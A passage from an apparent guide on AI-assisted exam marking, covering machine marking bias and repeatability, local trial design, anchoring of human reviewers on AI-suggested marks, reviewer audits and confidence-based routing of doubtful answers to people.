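A machine can give the right mark for the wrong reason. In the OpRaise essays, the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had longer and more complex sentences, or used a wider range of words or more linking words. Each effect was small, but the human marks had almost no relationship with any of these features, so examiners' preferences don't explain the pattern. A department can check for this by seeing whether the machine gives higher marks to the longer essays among those that examiners marked the same.

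A preference for varied vocabulary could disadvantage students who write in a second language. OpRaise warns that AI marking may affect some groups more than others, but it doesn't report results by group. Overall figures can hide such a difference. For example, if a machine takes 3 marks from one student in ten and gives a third of a mark to each of the rest, the mean difference is zero.

Comparing machine and human marks for each group of students can't reveal a bias that the machine shares with the examiners. Anonymous marking removes some sources of unfairness, but not prejudice against a dialect or style of argument.

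Repeatable marks can also be wrong, since a machine that gave every essay 60 would be perfectly repeatable. When OpRaise had 100 essays marked again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Gemini also had the narrowest spread of marks at Cambridge. The three models agreed with each other more than with the examiners, with a QWK above 0.74 for every pair of models. Agreement from a second model is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement from a second examiner would be.

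Poor repeatability is a problem in itself. In the chemistry exam, two runs on the same script typically differed by about 2 points out of 60, and by more than 5 in one case in twenty, so a student near the pass mark could pass or fail depending on which run counted. When Kay and colleagues had each model mark 15 essays five times, the newer GPT-5.1 was less consistent than GPT-4o.

Finally, the human marks used to judge the machine may be wrong. In Estonia's real 12th-year exam, two people mark every essay, and a third marks it if they differ by more than 30%. According to Karjus and colleagues, 8.5% of the 7,672 essays in 2024 needed a third marker. Of the 96 students who appealed, 60% gained marks. In the chemistry exam, one student named titanium (Ti) where the answer was thallium (Tl). The teaching assistant gave full marks, probably by misreading the handwriting. The model correctly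 gave none, but this counted as an error because it differed from the assistant's mark.

One remedy is to have a senior examiner settle the disagreements. Another, which Williamson and colleagues include in their framework, is to compare the marks with independent measures. If a machine's essay marks predict students' results in a separate oral exam as accurately as the examiners' marks do, some of the machine's apparent errors may be defensible marks.

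Agreement can also fall after a system goes live, because students who know that a machine is marking may start writing for the machine.

### A local trial, step by step

ai@cam advises universities to test AI on their own materials, students and marking practices before using it, and the gap between 63% at Cambridge and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan is a good reason to. The figures below are for the running cohort of 10,000 answers and are only illustrative.

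1. **Fix the plan.** Before anyone sees a result, write down which questions the machine would mark, at which level, with which version of the model and which prompt. Write down the limits it has to meet as well. It is very tempting to relax a limit after a near miss.

2. **Draw the sample.** Set aside 100 answers for adjusting the prompt, and draw a different 600 at random for the test. Very good answers, very bad ones and small groups of students will be scarce among the 600, so add extra answers of each kind. Leave these extras out of the overall error rate, which they would distort.

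3. **Mark blind.** Two examiners mark all 600 answers without seeing each other's marks or the machine's. At three minutes an answer, this takes 60 hours. The machine marks everything at least twice, with one run chosen in advance as the one that counts. Wherever any two of the three marks differ by more than the tolerance, a senior examiner sets the agreed mark without knowing which mark came from the machine. If the senior examiner saw only the answers on which the two examiners disagreed, any error that the examiners shared would stand and would count against the machine.

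4. **Compare the machine with the examiners.** Calculate QWK between the two examiners, then between the machine and each of them separately. Then count how often each of the three was wrong against the agreed marks. Suppose each examiner got 18 answers wrong (3%) and the machine got 30 wrong (5%). The machine's true error rate could then be anything from about 3.5% to 7%, or 350 to 700 wrong marks in the cohort before any checking. A sample of 600 is enough to reject a bad machine, but reliably telling 5% from 3% takes about 1,500 answers.

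5. **Break the results down.** Work out the mean difference for each band of marks, using the agreed marks to define the bands. Using one examiner's marks would make even a good machine look harsh at the top and generous at the bottom. Then do the same for each group of students. Testing the 0.10 limit for a group takes about 200 of its members, if the differences between machine and examiner have a standard deviation of about 0.7 times that of the marks. With 50 members, the margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction. For smaller groups, it is better to read every answer on which the machine and the examiners differ. Somebody should also read all the largest errors, whoever the students are, because that is how the school with the unusual method would come to light.

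6. **Apply the stopping rule.** The university might refuse to go ahead if the machine's QWK is more than 0.10 below the examiners', if it is more than one mark out on average in any band, or if any group's difference is above 0.10 and nobody can find a good reason for it. The rule should continue during live marking, with seeds for the machine as well as for people. At an error rate of 5%, the machine should get about 10 of every 200 seeds wrong, and it would get 17 or more wrong by chance only about one time in forty. If it does, its marks stop going out and examiners take over the question until somebody finds the cause. A new model version or a new prompt means a new trial.

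The university can stop using machine marking only if it still has people who can mark. OpRaise warns that once staff and money have moved elsewhere, an institution may find it hard to go back to human marking, or even to collect the good human marks that further tests would need.

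## Level 3: marks suggested by AI and confirmed by a person

At level 3, AI suggests a mark for every answer, and a person reads the answer and confirms or changes the mark before it takes effect. The screen might show an essay beside "Suggested mark: 12/20" and a button for accepting the mark. How safe this arrangement is depends on the share of wrong suggestions that readers correct, which researchers have studied much less than the accuracy of the suggestions.

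### Checking a mark instead of forming one

A lecturer marking an essay without help reads it, compares it with the mark scheme and arrives at, say, 14 out of 20. If the screen already shows a suggested mark of 12, the lecturer instead decides whether 12 is wrong. If 12, 13 and 14 are all defensible, the lecturer has no reason to change the 12, and the student gets two marks fewer than the same lecturer would have given unaided. By the usual standard, nobody has made an error. But if the AI's marks are slightly low for one style of writing, the confirmed marks will be slightly low too, even though a person has read every essay.

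Anchoring also makes the 12 look more reasonable than it otherwise would. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts the classic demonstration, in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, though the wheel had no bearing on the question. A suggested mark does have some bearing on the essay, so it deserves some weight, but lecturers can't easily tell how much they have given it.

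Experienced markers may be as easily swayed by a suggested mark as novices. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally strongly, although the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it. Asking lecturers whether suggested marks sway them is therefore unlikely to show whether they do.

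Having a second language model check the first one's mark does not help either if the second model receives that mark. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, seven of eight models gave measurably lower scores when the prompt included details of an earlier evaluation.

### The Greek experiment

The most direct evidence on whether teachers correct wrong marks comes from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), a preregistered experiment in Greece. The participants were 1,339 serving teachers recruited through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums.

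Each teacher reviewed one student exercise in their own subject, which came with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. They also randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. A list beside the work showed which answers were correct, so teachers could find the fair mark by counting. They then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

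The outcome was the "grading fairness gap", the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. If the fair mark was 8, a teacher who left a harsh 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

| Error in the 5/10 | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
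| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The adjusted effect comes from a regression that controls for each teacher's subject, county, age, experience, usual leniency and other characteristics. For harsh marks, it is 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap under the colleague label. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The result held when the researchers allowed the fair mark to be a point higher or lower. However, the 22% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 8% to 36%.

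With lenient marks the label made no measurable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases.

Much of the error also remained under every condition, which the 22% figure can obscure. When the suggested marks were harsh, the average gap after teachers' corrections was still about half of the original 3 points. When they were lenient, it was more than 60% of the original, whoever had supposedly given the marks. Goulas and colleagues describe teachers as correcting lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels, but the corrections could also be called equally poor. Teachers left these errors even though they had a list of the right and wrong answers in front of them.

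Some of that gap may have nothing to do with the suggested mark. Teachers may dislike giving anybody 2 out of 10, or may want to reward effort. A group who marked the same work without seeing any number would have settled this, but the experiment had none. It therefore measures the effect of believing that the number came from an AI, not the effect of seeing a number. The second effect matters more to a university choosing between level 3 and unaided marking.

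#### Why the label mattered

After entering their mark, teachers rated the supposed grader from −5 to +5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they could follow its reasons. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect each rating explained. For harsh marks, ability explained 73% of the effect and responsibility 47%, while the other three ratings were not significant. The two percentages overlap because the researchers tested each rating separately. For lenient marks, all five ratings mattered, and lower ratings of the AI were associated with fairer final marks.

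Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence". This is plausible, but the data don't fit it well. Teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether the marking was harsh or lenient, although the difference was smaller when it was harsh. The label's effect through ability is its effect on the ability rating multiplied by the rating's relationship with the gap. Since the first number is negative, the product can be positive only if the second is also negative, which would mean that teachers with a lower opinion of the grader left larger gaps. That is the opposite of deferring to a competent machine. Teachers also gave the ratings after the marks, so a teacher who had left the 5 alone might have rated the grader to match. Goulas and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, and it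 is much less secure than the evidence for the label's overall effect.

General scepticism about AI didn't stop the teachers from accepting its harsh grading mistakes. On average they were unwilling to let AI grade (−1.0 on the same scale) and found the idea ethically unacceptable (−1.3). "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou says in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

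The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. It was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those with little confidence with technology. Megalokonomou finds it concerning that the teachers most likely to adopt AI early deferred to it most. But the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, and the paper advises caution. It seems safe to conclude only that a department shouldn't rely on its AI enthusiasts to check marks the most sceptically.

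#### How far the result carries over

Real reviewing differs from this experiment in ways that could make it more or less effective. Each teacher saw one exercise, in a survey that typically took seven minutes, and no student's result depended on the answer. Real suggestions are mostly right, which may make a reviewer less careful, though a reviewer who sees hundreds of them can also learn where the tool makes mistakes. Real marking rarely comes with a list of which parts are correct. A real tool usually gives reasons for its marks, while these teachers had only a number and a label. The teachers were also all Greek, and were somewhat older and more likely to hold a doctorate than Greek teachers overall.

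If the result does carry over, the strongest students have the most to lose. Times Higher Education reported that language models mark essays generously on average, but in the OpRaise tests they gave the best essays too few marks. Harsh suggestions would then mainly affect excellent work, and teachers seem readier to leave those errors uncorrected.

### Trials under way and results from nearby tasks

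Goulas and his co-authors have registered a second trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), which would address the largest gap in the first. It randomly gives teachers no AI suggestion, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with a one-sentence rationale and some context about the task. Some of the suggestions are right and some are wrong. The researchers hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) registers a larger trial, in which 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten scripts. A third work alone, a third have an ordinary chatbot, and a third have an assistant the researchers have trained to be either fair or harsh. The researchers also vary the student's name to test whether AI reduces or increases bias. Neither registry entry lists any results, and in August 2026 Monash Business School still described the work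 on bias as a future project.

Completed experiments on similar tasks suggest that people sometimes reject a model's correct judgments as well as defer to its wrong ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged how well tutors had praised their students. A language model alone was up to 88% accurate, better than people with or without its help. Novices improved by following the model, but also followed it when it was wrong. Experienced tutors often overrode it when it was right. People also took longer with the model than without it.

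In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. A person reviewing AI-suggested marks can also trust the AI too little and change a right mark, or trust it too much and confirm a wrong one. Advice to "be more critical of the AI" would reduce wrong confirmations but could lead reviewers to change more marks that were right.

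### Setting up the review

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, over-reliance on automated advice varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. Whoever sets up a marking tool has at least some control over the interface and accountability.

The most important choice is probably when to show the lecturer the suggested mark. Many people would show it beside the essay from the start, since this is quickest. Hiding it until the lecturer has scrolled to the end makes it more likely that they have looked at the whole essay, but they can still anchor on the number if they haven't settled on a mark. It is safest for the lecturer to enter a mark before seeing the machine's. Goulas and colleagues showed every teacher the 5 from the start, so we can't tell from their results how much this would help.

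In *AI Knows Best?*, seeing a model's written reasoning made people rely on the model more. That is useful if the reasons help people tell good suggestions from bad ones, but harmful if they only make every suggestion more persuasive. A lecturer can check a specific reason, such as "the essay names no example", by looking for an example in the essay. A vague reason, such as "a competent but uneven argument", gives the lecturer nothing to look for and could accompany almost any mid-range mark.

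Reasons also differ in how long they take to check. In a randomised trial of FeedbackWriter, an AI tagged each item in the mark scheme as satisfied or missing, and teaching assistants reviewed the tags while writing feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports that the assistants easily corrected the AI when it wrongly tagged an item as missing, but found it harder to notice when it wrongly tagged one as satisfied. A single passage that meets the item is enough to refute a "missing" tag, whereas refuting a "satisfied" tag may require checking the whole essay.

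*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* concludes that such an AI could be stricter, because people can easily correct excessive strictness. That seems right for single items in a mark scheme, but it looks risky for a total mark after the Greek results, since a teacher can't tell from "5 out of 10" where to look. A sensible compromise is to keep the suggested marks as accurate as possible and, after lecturers have entered their own mark, to show them which criteria the AI flagged as missing.

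Accepting a suggestion should take as much effort as changing it. If confirming takes one click and changing takes 40 seconds of typing, the tool discourages corrections. Many administrators would create this imbalance by asking for a written reason, for the record, whenever a lecturer overrides the AI. *Bias in the loop*, a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task, found that requiring people to correct the errors they flagged reduced their engagement. One remedy is to leave the mark box empty, so that the lecturer types a number every time. Another is to ask for a written reason on every answer, naming the part of the mark scheme that decided the mark. At 15 seconds each, that adds about 42 hours for the cohort of 10,000. Asking for it on a random tenth of answers, whether or not the lecturer changes the mark, adds about four hours.

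Lecturers need enough time to read each essay, about two minutes for 500 words, and telling them to "review carefully" doesn't shorten the reading. Locking the accept button for two minutes is a poor substitute for paid hours, because a lecturer who is short of time can answer emails until it unlocks.

Reviewers also need practice. Megalokonomou, who is developing a training programme on this, says that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough and that they need to see when their own judgement is likely to fail. A department could adapt the standardisation that exam boards run. Before live marking, each reviewer would work through 20 answers, some with wrong suggested marks, and then find out which errors they missed.

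### A full reading saves little, and a glance catches little

Jisc required the colleges and universities in its pilot to keep a human in charge wherever AI marked work or gave feedback, but reports that this proved hard to maintain. One concern was that staff would skim the work and the AI's output and then click "next". Jisc attributes this risk to staff's expectations of AI rather than to laziness. Staff use AI to save work, so they expect to delegate something to it. If they must put significant effort into reviewing both the student's work and the AI's output, they may reasonably wonder why they are using AI at all.

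The *UALO Scalable Assessment Interim Report*, from University of the Arts London, similarly argues that academics can maintain quality only by checking and modifying everything AI has contributed to, and that this reduces the efficiency gain.

The following figures for the running cohort are invented. A lecturer working unaided takes three minutes per answer, two to read it and one to decide the mark, and gets 3% of marks wrong. The AI suggests the wrong mark for 8% of answers, or 800 in total. A lecturer who reads every answer with the suggestion in view takes two and a half minutes per answer and catches 60% of those errors, while one who glances at each answer takes half a minute and catches 20%.

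| Way of marking | Hours | Wrong suggestions caught | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 500 | – | 300 |
| Suggestion plus full reading | 417 | 480 of 800 | 320 |
| Suggestion plus glance | 83 | 160 of 800 | 640 |

The full reading saves a sixth of the time and leaves slightly more wrong marks than unaided marking. The glance saves more than 400 hours but more than doubles the number of wrong marks. To match the 300 wrong marks left by unaided marking, reviewers would have to catch 62.5% of the machine's errors (500 of 800). If they also wrongly changed 1% of the 9,200 correct suggestions, they would add 92 errors and would have to catch 74% of the machine's errors.

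Published evidence is mixed on whether AI suggestions save time. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* reports randomised trials from 2023 and 2024 in which AI grades on short answers differed very little, on average, from instructors' grades. It concludes that AI allows large productivity gains. But large errors in both directions can cancel out in an average, and the gains are large only if instructors can skip most of the checking or do it quickly. In the FeedbackWriter trial, teaching assistants took about as long with AI as without it, and spent much of that time checking suggestions one by one. Their feedback was better, so the tool was still worth having.

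Jisc's Tom Moule has moved to a similar argument. In Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), he suggests that AI may not save academics time but could let them "do more with the same" by giving richer and faster feedback. This is a reasonable case for drafting feedback with AI, but a weak one for level 3, because a lecturer can give richer feedback at level 2 without seeing a suggested mark.

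Level 3 saves more time where checking the AI's marking is much quicker than marking the work from scratch. If the AI reports a sign error in line 7 of a two-page calculation, a lecturer can verify it in seconds, when finding it might have taken minutes. If it reports no errors, the lecturer still has to read both pages. Level 3 therefore saves the most time on work with specific, visible mistakes and the least on a good essay.

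### Whether better design escapes the dilemma

Jisc replies that the dilemma comes from bad workflow. It recommends what it calls dual or parallel marking, the level 2 approach in which the educator makes notes before seeing the AI's output. To save time, the educator focuses on the work's overall quality and standout features, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes the detailed feedback. Moule adds that dividing the roles clearly makes it possible to verify that the person is doing the expert part.

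This deals with anchoring if the educator's notes include a mark, but it doesn't save time on the marks themselves. A lecturer who reads the whole essay and settles on a number has already done the full three minutes' work, so any saving has to come from the writing. If the lecturer forms only a general impression and leaves the criteria to the AI, nobody has properly checked the points for each criterion, which make up the whole mark on schemes that add them together.

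Parallel marking can reduce errors. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared human marks for 20 handwritten university exam papers with those of Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, and reviewed every question on which the two differed by half a mark or more. Twelve papers had no such differences, and the other eight produced 19 cases. The review changed the human mark to match the AI's in eight cases, and upheld the human mark or corrected the AI's in another eight. In the remaining three, where a student had drawn the right shape in the wrong plane, it raised the human marks on separate grounds. In total, the review changed the first human mark in 11 of the 19 cases.

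The sample is tiny, but it shows why a fixed rule about whose mark to accept would work badly. On two written-answer questions, the AI repeatedly gave one student credit for keywords when the reviewers did not think the student had earned it. On another student's paper, the reviewers upheld the AI's partial credit for the same two questions.

Suppose the lecturer marks the whole cohort first and gets 300 answers wrong. The machine makes the same mistake on 60 of those and gives the right mark for the other 240. It also gives the wrong mark for 740 answers that the lecturer marked correctly. That leaves 980 disagreements, and reviewing them at two minutes each adds 33 hours to the original 500. If the lecturer adopts the machine's mark in 60% of the cases where it is right and 5% of those where it is wrong, the number of wrong marks falls from 300 to 193. But a lecturer who sees the machine's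 mark last may still defer to it more often. If they adopt it in 90% of the cases where it is right and 25% of those where it is wrong, 269 wrong marks remain, which is a small improvement for 33 hours of extra work.

Graide, one of the tools in the pilot, finds patterns in the feedback an educator has already given and recommends similar comments for similar work, without using a large language model. The educator only has to verify that each comment reflects their earlier judgement, which should be easier than assessing a judgement that isn't their own. But this only checks that their marking is consistent. If they misjudged a valid method in the first 30 scripts, the tool will repeat the error, and they may not notice because it matches their earlier marking.

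#### Planting errors

None of these designs measures how many errors reviewers catch. A department can measure this by planting wrong suggestions on answers whose correct marks it already knows and counting how many the reviewers correct. The planted errors should resemble the machine's real ones in size and direction. An obvious error, such as a suggestion of 2 for an excellent essay, tests little more than whether the reviewer is paying attention. Some of the planted answers should carry correct suggestions, to show how often reviewers replace a correct mark with a wrong one. The best source of answers is the local trial, where examiners have already agreed the correct marks and the machine's mistakes are on record. The student always receives the agreed mark, whatever the reviewer does.

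Reviewing 200 planted wrong suggestions would take a little over eight hours. If reviewers correct 120 of them, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 67%, so the department still wouldn't know whether it was above the 62.5% it needs. It would need at least 139 corrections to be reasonably confident that it was. Results for individual reviewers are even less precise. With ten planted errors each, a reviewer who really catches 60% would catch three or fewer about one time in eighteen, so a score that low is a good reason to plant more errors for that reviewer but not to begin disciplinary action.

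#### Tracking override rates

The override rate, the share of suggestions that reviewers change, is very easy to collect. In *PyEvalAI* (2025), a test of AI marking on programming notebooks, human tutors changed the AI's score on 95 of 277 solutions, or 34%. They changed neither the score nor the feedback on 58%. These tutors were checking the AI's accuracy for research, so they probably looked harder than a lecturer would after several hours of marking.

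A low override rate is ambiguous on its own, but it is much easier to interpret once a trial has measured the machine's error rate, because reviewers can't have caught more errors than the number of marks they changed. If 8% of suggestions are wrong and reviewers change only 2%, they have caught at most a quarter of the errors, and at least 600 of every 10,000 marks released are wrong. A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors, since even those who change 10% of marks may be changing correct ones.

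Comparisons over time are also useful, provided that answers arrive in random order. If a reviewer changes 7% of suggestions in the first hour and 2% in the third, the reviewer is probably checking less carefully, since the AI is unlikely to have improved. If harsh and lenient errors were equally common in the trial but nearly all the overrides lower the mark, reviewers are probably leaving the harsh errors alone, as the Greek teachers did with the AI's. A department should use these figures for diagnosis and not as targets, because a lecturer who has to override 5% of suggestions can do it by adding a mark to every twentieth essay.

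A department can use planted errors and override rates to see when its reviewers are missing too much, but these checks don't give reviewers more time. If reviewers catch too few errors, the department can pay for slower reviewing, find a more accurate machine or return to unaided marking. In the cohort, unaided marking takes 83 hours longer than a full review of suggested marks, or about half a minute more per answer.

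## Level 4: AI marks most answers and sends the doubtful ones to people

At level 3 a person still reads every answer, which takes up most of the marking time. Level 4 can save more time because the AI's marks stand for most answers, and people mark only the ones it seems most likely to have got wrong. Choosing which answers go to people, called routing, takes five steps.

1. The machine marks every answer.
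2. The software gives each mark a confidence, an estimate of the chance that the mark is right.
3. It compares the confidence with a threshold that the organisation has chosen.
4. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the machine's mark stands and nobody reads the answer.
5. If it doesn't, a person marks the answer, preferably without seeing the machine's mark, and the person's mark counts.

Identifying the doubtful answers is the hard step. Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI systems don't necessarily reflect their real accuracy. Researchers have tried to improve these measures by adjusting the probabilities inside the model, or by having it mark the same answer many times.

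### Calibrated probabilities

If the software reports 80% confidence for 100 marks, about 80 of them should be right. Its confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of correct marks at every confidence level. The table below shows this check on invented data for 1,000 answers with agreed marks.

| Average confidence | Answers | Marks that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 (90%) | 5 points |
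| 80% | 250 | 175 (70%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 150 | 75 (50%) | 10 points |

This machine is overconfident in every row. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.07. Researchers often accept anything below 0.1, but the top row has 60 wrong marks where the confidence implied 30. Nobody would read the answers in that row, so an organisation should look at it separately.

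Calibration alone isn't enough to decide which answers to send to people. A machine that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the answers that need a person.

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, built a routing system around a small language model they had fine-tuned on marked answers. The system uses the highest probability the model assigns to any possible mark as its confidence. In fine-tuned models, this confidence is often about 99% even when the mark is wrong, so the researchers correct it with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a number, T, and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

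Suppose the model gives a probability of 99% to a mark of 3 and 1% to a mark of 2, or odds of 99 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become √99, or about 10 to 1, and the confidence falls to about 91%. The most likely mark is still 3, because temperature scaling only changes the model's confidence in a mark and never corrects the mark itself.

The researchers chose T separately for each of three collections of answers. The best T was 0.34 for the data-mining answers, which raises confidence, and 1.8 for the engineering answers, which lowers it. A T chosen for one exam could therefore make the confidence scores less accurate on another.

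Raikote and colleagues say that the system marks 35–65% of answers automatically with a QWK (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.80. In their detailed results, it reaches that level only when it marks 35% or 45% of answers, and it never does so on the school science answers.

| Source of the answers | Answers in the collection | Share marked automatically | QWK on those | QWK on the rest |
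|---|---|---|---|---|
| University data-mining course | 4,031 | 35% | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Engineering courses | 5,798 | 45% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| School science (best round) | 10,804 | 36% | 0.76 | 0.25 |

The routing helped, since agreement was much better on the answers that the system kept. But the data-mining result comes from a test on only 131 answers, of which the system kept 46. The published figures imply that fewer than half of those 46 marks matched the human mark exactly (21), while 20 were one mark out and 5 were further out, on questions worth 5, 8 or 10 marks. That may be acceptable with a tolerance of one mark.

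The system also retrains its model on the marks that people give to the doubtful answers. No teacher took part in this study, and the researchers used marks already on file. Before this retraining, QWK on the data-mining answers was 0.71 for questions that had appeared in the training data and 0.37 for new ones. The lower score is discouraging for exam boards that write new questions every session. When the researchers retrained a different model without mixing in older examples, its QWK fell from 0.86 to 0.03, so a retrained model needs testing again before its marks count.

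### Marking the same answer twenty times

An organisation that uses a model through a provider may not have access to the model's probabilities. It can still have the model mark the same answer repeatedly and see how much the marks vary, though this multiplies the cost.

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues tested this approach, which they called SURE, in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026). They used 46 students' answers to 130 coding exercises and open questions from a programming course at the University of Amsterdam. Three small OpenAI models marked each answer 20 times on a scale from 0 to 1 in quarter-point steps. The most common mark became the machine's mark, and the share of runs that gave it became the confidence. For example, if 13 of the 20 runs gave 0.75, the confidence was 65%.

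The researchers chose a threshold of 70% using the first assignment and tested it on the other four. Several people had already marked all the work, so the researchers simulated human review by replacing each doubtful AI mark with one of the human marks.

Pooling the marks of all three models worked best. It saved 26–58% of human marking time, depending on the assignment and the grader. Between 85% and 91% of students' assignment grades fell within the range of the human graders' grades, and none was more than 0.4 points outside it on the Dutch 10-point scale. Without human review, the same pooled marks put only 26–56% of grades within the range, and the furthest was 3.2 points outside it.

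Part of this improvement would have happened however poor the machine was. The range ran from the lowest to the highest grade that the human graders' marks would have produced, and the same graders supplied the replacement marks, so sending them more answers would have brought more grades into the range.

Single models were less reliable. One, gpt-oss-20b, saved 78–87% of marking time, but only 52–80% of the resulting grades fell within the human range. Its runs often gave the same wrong mark, so those answers never reached a person. Some of the time saved therefore came from errors that the software failed to flag, and a supplier's figure for time saved is of little use without an error rate.

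Korthals and colleagues also tried GPT-5, a much stronger model, with seven runs per answer. Routing saved about 93% of marking time, and 87% of course grades fell within the human range, compared with 78% without any review. The researchers suggest that models like this might remove the need for human review. That's possible for this course, where the worst unreviewed grade was only 0.6 points out. But GPT-5's marks hardly varied between runs even when they were wrong, so the variation was of little use for detecting errors. Pooling GPT-5 with two weaker models exposed more of its errors and brought 96% of course grades into range, but the time saved dropped to about 40%. As models become more consistent, repeated marking by one model may become less useful for identifying which answers need human review.

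### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold sends more answers to people and leaves fewer of the AI's errors uncorrected. On the engineering answers in the CHiL(L)Grader study, raising the threshold from 50% to 80% cut the share marked automatically from 90% to 45% and raised QWK on those answers from 0.67 to 0.84.

In the example cohort of 10,000 answers, suppose the AI marks the 6,000 with the highest confidence scores and gets 3% of them wrong, or 180. People mark the other 4,000, which are harder, and get 5% wrong, or 200. That makes 380 wrong marks, compared with 300 if people marked everything. At three minutes an answer, people would work 200 hours instead of 500, though the harder answers would probably take longer.

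The machine's error rate should be compared with people's error rate on the same answers, because the 3% for the machine and 5% for people come from different sets, and people have the harder one. Suppose people would make 300 errors if they marked the whole cohort, 200 of them on the hard answers. They would then make only 100 errors on the 6,000 easier answers, a rate of 1.7%. The machine makes 180 errors on those answers, so automating them adds 80 wrong marks.

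The next table adds a stricter and a looser threshold, again with invented rates. The machine would get 8% wrong if it marked the whole cohort, as in the level 3 example.

| Threshold | Machine keeps | Machine's errors | People's errors | Total wrong | Hours of marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People mark everything | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| Strict | 3,000 | 30 | 270 | 300 | 350 |
| Middle | 6,000 | 180 | 200 | 380 | 200 |
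| Loose | 9,000 | 540 | 80 | 620 | 50 |

The strict threshold saves 150 hours without adding any errors. Moving to the middle threshold saves another 150 hours but adds 80 wrong marks, and moving to the loose one saves a further 150 hours but adds 240. An organisation should check the error rate on the extra answers the machine marks at each step, as well as the average. At the middle threshold, the machine's average error rate is 3%, but its error rate on the second batch of 3,000 answers is 5%.

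These savings depend on how well the machine's confidence separates the answers it marks correctly from those it gets wrong. If confidence predicted errors no better than chance, as was the case for disagreement between models over student plots in the physics study, the machine would mark 8% of its 6,000 answers wrongly and people 3% of their 4,000, for a total of 600 wrong marks. A middle threshold would then produce about as many wrong marks as a loose one with good sorting.

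A threshold, like a prompt, needs testing on answers that weren't used to choose it. In a local trial with 600 answers, the machine would mark about 360 at the middle threshold and perhaps get 11 wrong. The true error rate could then be anywhere from about 1.7% to 5.4%, or about 100 to 320 wrong marks among the 6,000 machine-marked answers.

Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide how much a missed error matters compared with an unnecessary review. SURE's threshold came from a formula that treats the two as equally bad. That may suit weekly exercises, but a final examination needs a higher threshold.

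### Routing in the Texas state tests

Texas uses routing on a far larger scale. In December 2023, the state began using a scoring engine for most written answers in STAAR, its standardised school tests. The engine predicts human scores from features of an answer's writing and meaning, and is not a general language model. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

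Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the marking of 9.7 million answers in reading and writing. People scored 28.2% of them, and their scores replaced the engine's. The answers reached people by three routes:

- About 10% of all answers went to people at random, as a check on the engine and the scorers.
- About 16% had low confidence.
- About 2% looked unusual, for example because they contained many words that were missing from the training answers.

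"Low confidence" meant the bottom tenth of answers to each question, ranked by the engine's confidence. The share sent to people came to 16% because the contractor retrained the engine on that spring's answers and rescored everything, and an answer went to a person if either version put it in the bottom tenth. This kind of cut-off keeps the workload predictable but doesn't control the error rate. If the engine's scores are doubtful for a third of the answers to a question, most of those scores can still stand without human review.

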